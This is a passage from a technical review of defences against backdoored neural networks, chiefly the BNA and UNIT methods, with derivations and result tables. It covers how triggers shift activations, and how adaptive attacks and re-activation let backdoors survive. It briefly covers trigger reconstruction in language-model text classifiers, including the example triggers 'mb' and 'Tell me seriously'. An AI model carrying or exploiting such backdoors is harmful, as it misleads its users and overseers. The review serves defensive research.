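The main experiments measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the two histograms:

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

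Here p_i and q_i are the shares of clean and triggered activations in interval i. With clean shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and triggered shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the distance is 0.6. If the correction changes the triggered shares to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the distance drops to 0.1.

Ordinary counts are unsuitable for gradient descent. A small change in μ usually moves no activation across a boundary, so the histogram stays the same. BNA therefore uses a soft count, which for the interval from a to b is

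sigmoid(τ(z − a)) − sigmoid(τ(z − b))

With τ = 150 and an interval from 1.0 to 1.1, an activation of 1.05 counts as 0.999, one of 1.00 as 0.5, and one of 1.12 as 0.05. The count changes smoothly as an activation approaches a boundary.

BNA's exact settings matter little. For a patch backdoor, source accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 87.8% as τ rose from 10 to 1,000. Doubling the interval width changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Total variation, KL divergence and a third distance measure gave nearly identical fits.

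The soft count still gives no useful slope far from a boundary. The intervals cover the range of clean activations, with an open-ended interval on either side. In the example above, nearly all triggered activations would start in the top open-ended interval, several units above its boundary, so a small change in μ would hardly alter the histogram. Starting from values that match the two means and deviations would avoid this.

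Histograms also treat each neuron separately. Two neurons can both have the right distribution even when the wrong images produce their high values. The fit cannot detect this error, which would be most likely with triggers whose effect varies from image to image.

### The experiments tuned only the shift and the scale

Batch normalisation layers already subtract a stored mean and divide by a stored standard deviation. In the reported experiments, Li and colleagues tune those two numbers for each channel instead of adding h to the network. If the stored values equal the clean mean and deviation, the best new values are the mean and deviation of the triggered activations. For the neuron in the example, the mean would change from 1.0 to 6.0 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.6.

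The limits ω and ν appear in the formula, but neither version of the paper reports fitted values for them. In the journal version, *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) describe the tuned parameters as fewer than 10,000 means and standard deviations. A standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 batch normalisation channels, so two numbers per channel make 9,600, and fitting the limits as well would have doubled this.

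The ReLUs after many of these layers cut off negative values, but nothing limits positive ones. The results below are therefore evidence for shifting and rescaling, and they do not show whether clipping the tails would help further.

### Which inputs go through the altered network

BNA keeps the original network and uses the altered one only when a trigger could have caused the prediction. If the original network predicts a class that the detector has not flagged as a target, BNA accepts that prediction. Otherwise, it also runs the input through the altered network. BNA accepts the prediction if the two networks agree, but if they disagree, it flags the input as triggered and returns the altered network's answer. If there are several target classes, each has its own set of corrections.

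This protects most clean inputs, but not those that really belong to the target class. Their activations contain no trigger effect, but the correction subtracts it anyway. In the example, a clean activation of 1.0 becomes −3.2. With a weight of 2, its contribution to the target logit falls from 2 to −6.3, or to 0 if a ReLU follows.

On CIFAR-10, BNA flagged 92.5% to 99.7% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 6.0% to 19.8% of clean target-class images, depending on the attack. STRIP, an older detector, blends each input with clean images and flags it if the predictions remain unusually certain. With its false-positive rate set to 15%, STRIP detected 96.4% of images with a patch but only 2.0% of those with a WaNet warp. BNA detected 98.7% of the patched images and 99.6% of the warped ones.

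The 2021 detector flagged no clean target-class images in its main tests, but it was worse than BNA at recovering the true class of triggered images. With the chessboard trigger on all source classes, it identified the true class for 69.5% of them, compared with 87.9% for BNA. A defender might do better by using the 2021 detector to find triggered inputs and BNA to correct their classification. The two experiments trained their networks differently, so this combination would need testing.

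### Why the correction should restore the true class

Li and colleagues prove that the correction works in a simplified setting. There are two classes, and the trigger moves images from the source class to the target class. Clean source images are Gaussian with mean −c and standard deviation s in every direction. Triggered images have mean −c + e and standard deviation s_b, so e is the trigger's average effect on the input. The network has one hidden layer with batch normalisation and no ReLU. A neuron with weights w outputs

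a(x) = γ(w · x − m)/√V + β

where m and V are the stored mean and variance. The aim is to find new values m* and V* that give triggered images the same distribution of activations as clean source images.

The standard deviation comes first. It is proportional to s/√V for clean images and to s_b/√V* for triggered ones. Setting these equal and writing r for s_b/s gives

V* = r²V

The means must match too:

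(w · (e − c) − m*)/(r√V) = (−w · c − m)/√V

Solving for m* gives

m* = rm + (r − 1)(w · c) + w · e

If the trigger doesn't change the spread, r is 1. Then V* equals V and m* equals m + w · e, so the correction only subtracts the trigger's average contribution, as FIRE does.

Both versions of the paper print V* = rV, without the square. With r = 0.81, that formula would leave the triggered activations with only 90% of the clean standard deviation. The error does not affect the theorem, because the proof uses r as the ratio of the standard deviations. It does not affect the experiments either, because their new values come from gradient descent.

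The theorem covers partial corrections, which leave a share α of the distortion in place. The original network has α = 1 and the full correction has α = 0, with the stored mean and standard deviation interpolated linearly between them. According to the theorem, source accuracy rises steadily as α falls.

The proof is short if A stands for the source class's average lead over the target class on clean source images, and B for the change that the trigger makes to this lead. The network classifies more than half of the clean source images correctly, so A is positive. The attack succeeds more than half the time, so A + B is negative. Source accuracy is then

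Φ([rA + α(A + B − rA)]/d)

where Φ is the Gaussian probability of falling below a given point and d is a positive constant that depends on the weights and s_b. The factor multiplying α is negative, because A + B is negative and rA is positive. Reducing α therefore always increases source accuracy. At α = 0 it equals the network's accuracy on clean source images. Li and colleagues also assume that triggered images vary no more than clean ones, but the result holds without this condition.

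With r = 1, A = 4, B = −10 and d = 2, the original network classifies 0.1% of triggered images correctly. Removing half of the distortion raises this to 31%, removing three quarters to 77%, and removing all of it to 98%. A rough correction may therefore still let most attacks succeed.

The theorem covers only a single path, along which all neurons improve together, so it does not show that every reduction in the distance between histograms improves accuracy. The experiments contain a counterexample. *Neural Cleanse* also estimates the trigger, but then retrains the whole network on correctly labelled images with the estimated trigger added. For the patch backdoor, this reduced the KL divergence to 0.0045, compared with 0.0291 for BNA, but source accuracy was lower, at 85.3% compared with 88.4%.

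Li and colleagues attribute this to the retraining, which adjusts about 11 million parameters using 1,000 images and lowered clean accuracy to 88.0%. Even if the retrained network processes triggered images exactly like clean ones, it classifies them only as accurately as clean ones. BNA instead matches the triggered activations to the clean activations of the original, more accurate network.

### Results on CIFAR-10

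The main tests used ResNet-18 networks and 100 clean images per class. The table gives results, in per cent, for attacks that redirect all classes to one target.

| Trigger | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Source accuracy, after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 95.7 | 1.4 | 88.4 | 91.2, 90.3 |
| Faint chessboard | 96.9 | 1.3 | 87.9 | 91.4, 90.7 |
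| Six-pixel pattern | 99.9 | 0.3 | 89.2 | 91.4, 90.7 |
| Faint whole-image pattern | 98.9 | 0.4 | 83.8 | 91.3, 90.1 |
| Single pixel | 89.1 | 1.0 | 88.6 | 91.4, 90.6 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 91.5 | 0.4 | 85.3 | 90.3, 89.5 |
| Clean-label | 93.0 | 5.9 | 80.6 | 90.6, 89.7 |
| Blended picture | 97.3 | 12.8 | 62.5 | 92.6, 89.4 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 99.9 | 1.6 | 33.6 | 92.7, 87.2 |

The chessboard result shows the benefit of BNA's shifting of activations, which can cancel the many small changes that an upper bound misses. With the chessboard at a strength of 3/255, BNA left attack success at 4.0% and source accuracy at 87.8%. Wang and colleagues measured a source accuracy of 52.1% for MMAC, but the comparison is rough because they used a ResNet-32 and half as many clean images.

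Li and colleagues also compared BNA with six methods that change the network's weights, choosing the best settings for each. BNA had the highest source accuracy for each of the first six triggers in the table, and also when the same triggers redirected every class to the next. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points. Fitting took 150 to 162 seconds per network, compared with 20 minutes to train one from scratch.

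Clean accuracy drops more when every class is a target, because every input must then go through an altered network. It fell by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points for the first six triggers with a single target, and by 1.4 to 4.9 points with all classes as targets.

BNA is much weaker against the last two triggers in the table. One blends a cartoon picture into the whole image, and the other adds a faint sine-wave pattern of stripes. With the stripes, few images were still classified as the target, but about 65% were assigned to a class that was neither the target nor the true one. The best of the other methods did no better, with a source accuracy of 60.0% for the blended picture and 32.7% for the stripes.

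The average clean accuracy for the stripes also hides a large loss in the target class. Only about a tenth of CIFAR-10 test images belong to that class, and BNA can change few other clean predictions. A drop of 5.5 percentage points therefore means that more than half of the clean target-class images became misclassified, unless the detector also flagged other classes by mistake. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, BNA reduced the patch's success rate from 91.4% to 0.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.3% to 79.4%. By the same calculation, that drop would be over two thirds of the target class.

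BNA did better on other datasets. On the German traffic signs, it reduced the attack success rate to at most 1.2% for five triggers, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, source accuracy was between 52% and 65%, compared with clean accuracy of about 68%. The paper's text gives a maximum attack success rate of 1.3% across these datasets, but its table lists 5.2% for the chessboard on CIFAR-100.

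### Detecting an attack before repairing the network

Most repair methods treat every network as if it had a backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that a defender should first test for one and leave the network alone if the test finds nothing. To support this, they applied five repair methods to a clean ResNet-18. Clean accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points with ANP, which removes sensitive neurons, by 6.8 points with I-BAU, and by between 0.4 and 3.4 points with the other three. BNA did not reduce accuracy, because the detector found no attack and BNA left the network unchanged.

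Detection also identifies the class for BNA to protect, so most clean inputs keep their original predictions even in a backdoored network. With the patch backdoor, BNA reduced clean accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.1 to 6.2 points for the other methods.

This argument assumes that the detector finds the attack. If the detector misses it, BNA leaves the network unchanged and the attack succeeds as often as before. *Neural Cleanse* has the same weakness. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tested *Neural Cleanse* on a network with the stripes backdoor. Attack success was 98.27% and clean accuracy 84.48% both before and after the defence, as one would expect after a missed detection. Ordinary fine-tuning, which does not depend on detection, reduced attack success to 2.37%.

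The choice therefore depends on how common backdoors are and how often the detector misses them. MMAC needs no detector, but it lowered accuracy by about four percentage points in networks without a backdoor. That loss is hard to justify if almost all networks are clean, unless a missed backdoor could cause serious harm.

Li and colleagues' detector also relied on information that a real defender would lack. They searched for small patches when the attack used a patch and for faint changes when it used another kind of trigger. A defender who doesn't know the kind of trigger would have to run both searches. The threshold of seven MADs failed for the WaNet warp, so they lowered it to three.

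For Gaussian scores, seven MADs correspond to 4.7 standard deviations, but three correspond to only 2.0. A single-target attack on CIFAR-10 leaves 81 class pairs unaffected, and three or four of these would exceed the three-MAD threshold by chance. In the tested networks, a gap separated the real pairs from the others, but only someone who already knew which pairs were real could see it. A false alarm on a clean network would lead BNA to apply its correction to a class that no attacker had targeted.

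### When the estimated trigger is wrong

BNA can fail even when it finds the right target class, because it bases its correction on the estimated trigger's effect on each neuron. Suppose the real trigger raises one neuron's activation from 1.0 to 6.0, but the estimated trigger reaches the target class through a different neuron. The estimated trigger does not change the first neuron, so BNA does not correct it, and the activation stays at 6.0. BNA shifts the second neuron instead, which the real trigger does not affect. The backdoor can then survive, and the unnecessary shift distorts activations on clean images of the target class.

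Retraining may depend less on reconstructing the trigger accurately. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), retraining with random images in place of the trigger can reduce attack success to below 30% if the defender knows the target class. The paper still argues for accurate reconstruction, because some attacks hide the trigger among ordinary features of the source class and an imprecise search may recover those features instead. The paper also found that triggers covering the whole image were much harder to detect and repair, which fits BNA's poor results with the blended picture and the stripes.

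*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on backdoors, describes similar limits. Trigger reconstruction worked well in some settings, which made up more than half of the programme's datasets. But the search assumes a small trigger with a consistent effect, and it can fail if several triggers lead to the same class. This would be a particular problem for BNA, which fits one correction per target class, because two triggers that shift a neuron by different amounts would need two corrections.

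An attacker can also make the search harder. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) describes two such attacks. GRASP makes the trigger harder to find with gradient-based search, and BELT stops patterns that resemble the trigger from working. Neither noticeably weakens the real trigger. However, patterns quite different from the trigger can sometimes activate the same backdoor. Such a pattern is good enough for BNA if it shifts the same neurons by similar amounts.

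Trigger reconstruction also works inconsistently in language models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several search methods on text classifiers. Three of them recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate but not others. They did much worse than the paper's own method on the trigger "Tell me seriously."

Searching inside the network may work better for large or diffuse triggers. *InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by working with CLIP's internal representation of the image. According to the paper, this can recover triggers that change the whole image as well as patches. The defender then uses the reconstructed trigger to find and tune the affected activations, much as in BNA.

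Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, do not reconstruct an input trigger at all. For each class k, they find the smallest shift in the last hidden layer that would move every clean image into that class:

minimise ½‖s_k‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s_k + x_i) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image i

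Here x_i is the image's list of activations and w_k is the list of weights for class k. For each rival class, only the image hardest to move matters, so CIFAR-10 gives just nine constraints. With a single rival, a weight difference of (2, −1) and a hardest image that trails by 6, the smallest shift is (2.4, −1.2), which adds exactly 6 to the difference in scores.

A backdoor moves the target class's boundary closer to the clean images, so an unusually small shift points to the target class. Iwahana and colleagues found that this shift correlated strongly with the real trigger's effect on the same layer. They then retrained the network to classify clean images correctly even with the shift added. The method does not search for an input pattern, but it assumes that the trigger's effect is close to the smallest one that works. A trigger that pushes activations much further than necessary, or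 in a different direction, would fit this assumption less well.

Some backdoors may be detectable without any trigger. *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the network by storing its numbers at lower precision. The paper reports that the activations of backdoor-related neurons drift even on ordinary inputs, and its defence corrects the activations layer by layer.

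## Tightening each bound until accuracy falls: UNIT

BNA works only if the defender finds the target class and reconstructs a good substitute for the trigger. *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) drops both requirements and returns to fitting an upper bound for each neuron, as MMBM does. The defender has 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10) and a trained image classifier that may contain a backdoor. UNIT lowers the bounds step by step and uses some of those images to measure how much accuracy the network loses.

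The method assumes that a trigger pushes some activations well above their clean range. To check this, Cheng and colleagues trained 11 ResNet-18 networks, each with a different backdoor. In one late layer, they picked the 1% of neurons that mattered most for classifying triggered images and compared their activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. The two sets of activations were clearly separate in every backdoored network. In a clean network, adding a patch made no visible difference. This selection favours neurons that the trigger affects, so the comparison does not show that the whole backdoor depends on them.

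### One z-score for every neuron

Before fitting individual bounds, Cheng and colleagues tried a simpler rule that set each neuron's bound at its mean activation plus Z standard deviations. They measured the mean and standard deviation separately for each neuron on clean images, but used the same Z for all of them. They tested the rule against DFST, an attack that uses an image generator to give the whole photograph a sunny look, which acts as the trigger. DFST's training also discourages the network from recognising the trigger by simple features. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 99.77%.

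| Bounds | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 3.5 for every neuron | about 90% | about 20% |
| Z = 1.5 for every neuron | about 40% | about 4% |
| Fitted separately by UNIT | 91.6% | 4.0% |

No single Z gave both high accuracy and a low attack success rate. A Z low enough to stop the trigger also clipped neurons that the backdoor did not depend on, removing the information in their highest activations.

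Cheng and colleagues equate Z = 3 with the 98th percentile, although they assume Gaussian activations, for which it would be the 99.87th. The 98% may be a slip, but if it describes the measured activations, about 2% of them exceed the bound, 15 times the Gaussian share, so their tails are much heavier than Gaussian ones. An exponential distribution, whose tail thins out more slowly than a Gaussian's, would have 98.2% of its values below the bound.

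A uniform bound distorts heavy-tailed neurons more. At Z = 1.5, clipping lowers the mean of a Gaussian neuron by 0.03 standard deviations and that of an exponential neuron by 0.08. At Z = 3, the reductions are 0.0004 and 0.018. To clip as few values as a Gaussian neuron does at Z = 3, an exponential neuron needs a bound 5.6 standard deviations above its mean, which lets a trigger raise the activation much further.

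### Neurons with mixed roles

Cheng and colleagues divide neurons into three groups. Benign neurons respond to ordinary features, backdoor neurons respond to the trigger, and hybrid neurons respond to both. Hybrid neurons are a problem for pruning because it either removes a neuron completely or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a neuron outputs up to 2.0 when an image contains fur and 6.0 when it contains the trigger. Pruning the neuron removes its response to the trigger, but the network can then no longer use it to recognise fur. Bounding its output at 2.0 instead leaves the response to fur unchanged and reduces the response to the trigger by two thirds.

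RNP, a pruning method, removes neurons that react strongly when the network unlearns and then relearns its task. One experiment tested it on the Reflection backdoor, whose trigger makes a second picture appear as if reflected in glass. As RNP removed more neurons, clean accuracy and attack success fell together, so no pruning level kept accuracy high and attack success low. UNIT reduced attack success to 6.63% with a clean accuracy of 91.44%.

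Later studies found much the same in other kinds of network. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested pruning against a clean-label attack on spiking networks. When clean accuracy was allowed to fall by at most four percentage points, pruning left attack success unchanged in three settings and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already used for clean inputs. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested pruning followed by retraining on a language model with 124 million parameters that reasons in hidden activations instead of words. Accuracy and attack success again fell together.

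A limit on accuracy loss can also stop pruning too early. *TARE* (2026) limited the pruning method ANP to a loss of two percentage points. ANP then removed the backdoor in only 3 of 14 cases and left an average attack success rate of 51%.

Hybrid neurons are a reason to avoid pruning, but clipping is not the only alternative, because retraining can change a hybrid neuron without removing it. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that its method left fewer backdoor and hybrid neurons in the last two convolutional layers of a speech network. With more than 10% of the clean data, the method kept accuracy above 90% and lowered attack success to around 5% or less.

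### How UNIT fits the bounds

UNIT gives each neuron its own bound in every layer. In a convolutional layer, each position in a feature map can have a separate bound, while MMBM uses one for the whole map. The fitting works as follows:

1. Split the clean images into a fitting set and a validation set in a ratio of four to one, or 2,000 and 500 images for CIFAR-10. Measure the original network's accuracy on the validation set.
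2. Set each bound to the neuron's clean mean plus four standard deviations, and set α to 0.001.
3. Adjust the bounds by gradient descent to lower the loss L, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. Measure the clipped network's accuracy on the validation set. If it has fallen by more than two percentage points, halve α. Otherwise, double it.
5. If the drop is within two points and the bounds add up to less than in any earlier acceptable round, save them.
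6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, usually 50 times, and use the saved bounds.

The loss is

L = average cross-entropy + α × ‖σ‖₁

where σ is the list of bounds. Cross-entropy is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability, and it is calculated here on the fitting set. The L1 norm ‖σ‖₁ is the sum of the bounds' absolute values, or simply their sum in a ReLU network.

The two terms push each bound in opposite directions. If α is 0.008, a bound settles where lowering it by another 0.1 would raise the average cross-entropy by about 0.0008. The more a neuron's high activations matter for clean images, the higher its bound settles, so UNIT in effect gives each neuron its own Z.

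UNIT's L1 penalty also avoids a weakness of MMBM, whose penalty pulls less on each bound in a wide layer, because the L1 penalty has the same gradient, α, for every positive bound. Unlike MMBM, UNIT trains on the correct labels. It checks the result on held-out images to guard against overfitting.

Clean accuracy can fall by more than the limit of two percentage points. In the main tests, it fell by an average of 2.49 points, and by as much as 3.38. The limit corresponds to ten of the 500 validation images, and choosing the tightest of many acceptable sets favours bounds that happened to do well on those images.

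The bounds may move only slightly from their starting values. UNIT uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam typically changes a value by about the learning rate in each update. If each round makes one update, as the printed algorithm suggests, 50 rounds would lower a bound by only about 0.05. That could matter for a neuron with small activations but would hardly change a bound of 3.0.

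In one test with a blended trigger, attack success fell from 100% to 5.49% after ten rounds and to 4.91% after 50, so the starting bounds may provide much of the protection against simple attacks. The starting bounds cannot explain the DFST result, because a uniform Z of 3.5, which is tighter, left attack success at about 20%. The public code, Megum1's *UNIT*, uses different defaults from the paper, with 300 rounds and an allowed accuracy loss of three percentage points.

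### Results on 14 attacks

The main tests used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned. Cheng and colleagues gave seven other defences the same clean images. The table shows attack success, in per cent, for nine of the 14 attacks and three of the other defences. I-BAU and SEAM both retrain the network. SEAM trains it first on random labels, to erase the backdoor, and then on the correct ones.

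| Trigger | No defence | ANP | I-BAU | SEAM | UNIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100.00 | 3.26 | 3.66 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Pattern chosen to excite certain neurons (Trojan) | 100.00 | 58.88 | 11.58 | 12.69 | 2.17 |
| Clean-label | 98.46 | 18.18 | 5.52 | 23.04 | 1.09 |
| Input-aware | 97.96 | 5.49 | 62.45 | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| Reflection | 99.33 | 93.28 | 87.85 | 21.37 | 6.63 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 99.80 | 36.79 | 22.11 | 0.68 | 1.74 |
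| Warp (WaNet) | 99.80 | 0.61 | 12.01 | 1.44 | 2.44 |
| Photo filter | 99.59 | 5.10 | 7.24 | 5.89 | 4.98 |
| Adap-Blend | 82.80 | 69.51 | 19.97 | 24.19 | 15.03 |
| **Average of all 14** | **98.39** | **27.31** | **24.36** | **8.08** | **3.20** |

UNIT reduced average attack success from 98.39% to 3.20%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%. The other seven defences had higher average attack success and lower average clean accuracy, between 89.67% and 91.48%. ANP did better than UNIT against the warp trigger. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the trigger covering the whole image, varying between images and resembling natural features.

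UNIT's advantage against the patch was larger when the attacker poisoned very few images. With only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, attack success was 37.27% after ANP and 99.84% after Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs. UNIT reduced it to 1.44%. Against the warp at the same poisoning rate, ANP was again better, with 1.44% attack success compared with 4.07% for UNIT.

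These results do not include source accuracy, so it is unclear how many triggered images regained their true class. BNA's figure for the stripes was similar to UNIT's 1.74%, but BNA gave only a third of the striped images the right label, and the same could be true of UNIT.

UNIT's results cannot be compared closely with those of MMBM and MMAC either, because it used five times as many clean images and a different network. It did slightly better than both on the patch, warp, input-aware and clean-label triggers. Cheng and colleagues did not test the faint chessboard trigger, which MMBM had failed to stop. Fitting took about 20 seconds, roughly as long as for MMBM and far less than for MMAC, although the hardware may have differed. Clipping added around 2.5% to the time taken to classify 10,000 images.

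### Clipping or zeroing, and in which layers

In the hardware-fault experiments on image classifiers, replacing an out-of-range activation with zero usually worked better than replacing it with the bound. Cheng and colleagues found that clipping to the bound worked better against backdoors. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate was 5.60% with clipping and 15.19% with zeroing, and clean accuracy was slightly higher with clipping (91.70% compared with 90.92%). The paper exaggerates the gap by comparing zeroing's average over those six attacks with clipping's average over all 14, which is 3.20%.

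Hybrid neurons may explain the difference between faults and backdoors. A corrupted bit carries no information about the input, so zero is often a good guess for the missing value. But a high activation in a hybrid neuron may come from an ordinary feature, and clipping keeps part of that response.

UNIT also needs to cover the whole network. On the same six attacks, bounding only the first two layers left an average attack success rate of 52.83%, and bounding only the last two left 18.59%. For two simple triggers, the patch and the Trojan pattern, bounding the last two layers worked slightly better than bounding the first two, so protecting the early layers was not essential, although Cheng and colleagues suggest that networks detect simple triggers there. DFST and Adap-Blend required bounds on all layers. They succeeded 34.76% and 57.76% of the time with only the last two layers bounded,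 but 4.02% and 15.03% with all layers bounded.

### Adap-Blend, Narcissus and COMBAT

Adap-Blend was the hardest of the 14 main attacks. Its training reduces the distance between clean and triggered images in the network's hidden layers, and the trigger used in the attack differs from those in the training images. UNIT lowered its success rate from 82.80% to 15.03%.

Two other attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT, were harder still. Both are clean-label attacks. Cheng and colleagues tested them separately and compared UNIT with five more recent defences:

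| Defence | Narcissus: attack success | Narcissus: clean accuracy | COMBAT: attack success | COMBAT: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.48% | 92.67% | 88.74% | 94.00% |
| CLP | 84.64% | 87.98% | 50.93% | 90.07% |
| FST | 41.49% | 86.86% | 73.79% | 91.66% |
| RNP | 79.96% | 89.17% | 72.57% | 90.99% |
| FT-SAM | 43.61% | 89.12% | 62.42% | 89.22% |
| Super-FT | 59.48% | 89.31% | 59.31% | 90.61% |
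| UNIT | 37.97% | 88.74% | 48.58% | 90.13% |

CLP and RNP prune the network, and the other three alternatives retrain it. UNIT had the lowest attack success against both Narcissus and COMBAT, but more than a third of Narcissus attacks and almost half of COMBAT attacks still worked. Clean accuracy fell by nearly four percentage points, about twice the allowed drop. Adding these two attacks to the 14-attack average would raise UNIT's average attack success from 3.20% to 8.21%.

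Cheng and colleagues suggest that Narcissus and COMBAT produce triggered activations too similar to clean ones for a bound to separate them. Correct labels alone do not explain the difficulty, because UNIT reduced the success rate of an older clean-label attack to 1.09%. The suggestion is plausible, but the paper does not show the activations for either attack, so it does not establish how much they overlap with clean ones.

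### The cost on clean networks

A defender who applies UNIT to every network will mostly apply it to clean ones. UNIT lowered accuracy by 0.32 to 2.83 percentage points in six clean networks trained on four image datasets. The largest loss was in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which fell from 95.08% to 92.25%. MMAC lowered accuracy more than this on clean CIFAR-10 networks.

The defender can set a lower limit on the loss. Cheng and colleagues varied it for the Trojan backdoor, which succeeded every time before UNIT:

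| Allowed loss on validation images | Clean accuracy on test images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.73% | 100.00% |
| 0.01% | 94.08% | 4.01% |
| 0.1% | 93.89% | 3.56% |
| 2% | 92.38% | 2.17% |
| 5% | 88.36% | 1.40% |
| 10% | 84.21% | 1.12% |

The strictest limit on accuracy loss removed most of the backdoor and reduced test accuracy by only 0.65 percentage points. The default limit lowered accuracy by another 1.70 points and stopped fewer than two more attacks per hundred. For this trigger, the default is hard to justify unless an attack would be very harmful. A harder trigger such as DFST may need the default's tighter bounds, but the experiment did not include one.

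The first two limits should have had the same effect. One image is 0.2% of a 500-image validation set, so neither limit allows a net loss of even one correct classification. The small difference between their results probably comes from random variation between runs.

### One test on a vision transformer

Cheng and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with a patch, then placed bounds on each attention layer. Attack success fell from 100% to 5.78%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.44% to 95.21%, so the error rate on clean images roughly tripled.

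The result shows that the method can work outside convolutional networks, but it comes from one model and one of the easiest triggers. UNIT also sets only an upper bound on activations. Attention layers can produce large negative values too, and the bound has no effect on a trigger that acts through them.

### Backdoors in sigmoid and tanh networks

UNIT's test of different activation functions shows that limiting activations does not by itself defend against backdoors. Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with sigmoid, tanh and other functions on data containing a patch backdoor.

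| Activation function | Output range | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 and above | 100.00% | 0.78% | 94.82% | 92.46% |
| Leaky ReLU | unlimited | 100.00% | 0.96% | 94.17% | 92.02% |
| Softplus | above 0 | 99.97% | 1.58% | 88.08% | 87.19% |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 1 | 99.80% | 5.31% | 80.43% | 77.62% |
| Tanh | −1 to 1 | 99.98% | 6.03% | 90.95% | 88.14% |

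The backdoor worked almost every time in the sigmoid and tanh networks until UNIT added tighter bounds. A trigger only needs to raise a neuron's activation well above its usual values. Suppose a sigmoid neuron averages 0.2 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the trigger raises it to 0.95. That is 15 standard deviations above the mean but still within the sigmoid's range. With a weight of 10, the neuron's contribution to the target logit rises from 2 to 9.5. A bound of 0.35, three standard deviations above the mean, limits the contribution to 3.5.

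A sigmoid or tanh limits activations while the network learns the backdoor, so training can compensate by using larger weights or more neurons. UNIT adds its bounds after the weights are fixed, so training cannot adapt the backdoor to them unless the attacker planned for them.

In the paper's table, the sigmoid and tanh networks still had attack success rates of 5.31% and 6.03% after UNIT was applied, and each lost 2.81 percentage points of accuracy. These results contradict the paper's text, which reports attack success below 1.6% and an accuracy loss of less than two points for every activation function. UNIT may have done worse on these two networks because sigmoid and tanh squeeze activations into a narrow range, which brings triggered and clean values closer together. The missing lower bound could also contribute for tanh, but it cannot explain the sigmoid result, since sigmoid outputs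 are never negative.

### Later comparisons

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Few papers tested defences against clean-label attacks, and hardly any against attackers who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues repeated some evaluations with harder datasets and stealthier attacks, the defences did substantially worse.

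UNIT has the first of these weaknesses, since most of its tests used CIFAR-10 and none used ImageNet. But its tests did include clean-label attacks and three adaptive attacks. In one adaptive attack, the attacker trained the network to keep triggered activations close to clean ones. In another, the trigger patch worked only on images from one class, and UNIT reduced the attack's success rate to at most 4.40%. MMAC had done much worse against a single-class attack, but that attack used the faint chessboard as its trigger. In the third, the attacker trained the network to ignore noisy copies of the trigger, and UNIT still reduced the success rate to about 1%.

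More recent defences have done well against the attacks that were difficult for UNIT, though not in direct comparisons with it. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* tested defences against DFST using 1% of the clean data. Fine-Pruning and RNP left attack success at 100% and 99.86%, while the paper's own method reduced it to 0.70% and kept clean accuracy at 94.57%. In UNIT's own paper, using 1% of the training data, UNIT reduced attack success to 3.90% with a clean accuracy of 88.59%.

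*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports much lower success rates for the Narcissus and Adap-Blend attacks than UNIT achieved. A retraining method called IBU reduced them to 0.48% and 0.00%, while lowering clean accuracy by 4.90 and 3.68 percentage points. Another retraining method, SAU, reduced the success rates to 10.30% and 5.50%. As in UNIT's tests, the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, but they started with lower clean accuracy.

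The same study tried to revive the backdoors after retraining had apparently removed them. In the network that SAU had repaired, one type of re-activation attack raised the success rate of Narcissus to 93.78%. A backdoor can therefore remain even when the attack success rate is low after a defence. With UNIT it does remain, because the method leaves every weight unchanged, so anyone who copies the weights without the bounds also copies the original backdoor.

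Cheng and colleagues fitted UNIT's bounds for a ResNet-101, a much deeper network than ResNet-18, in about a minute, and bounding only the output of each residual block cut that time by a quarter. Ahlers and colleagues object that UNIT, like MMAC, needs compute-intensive optimisation at deployment, but for UNIT this seems overstated.

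## Two-sided intervals in text classifiers: BadActs

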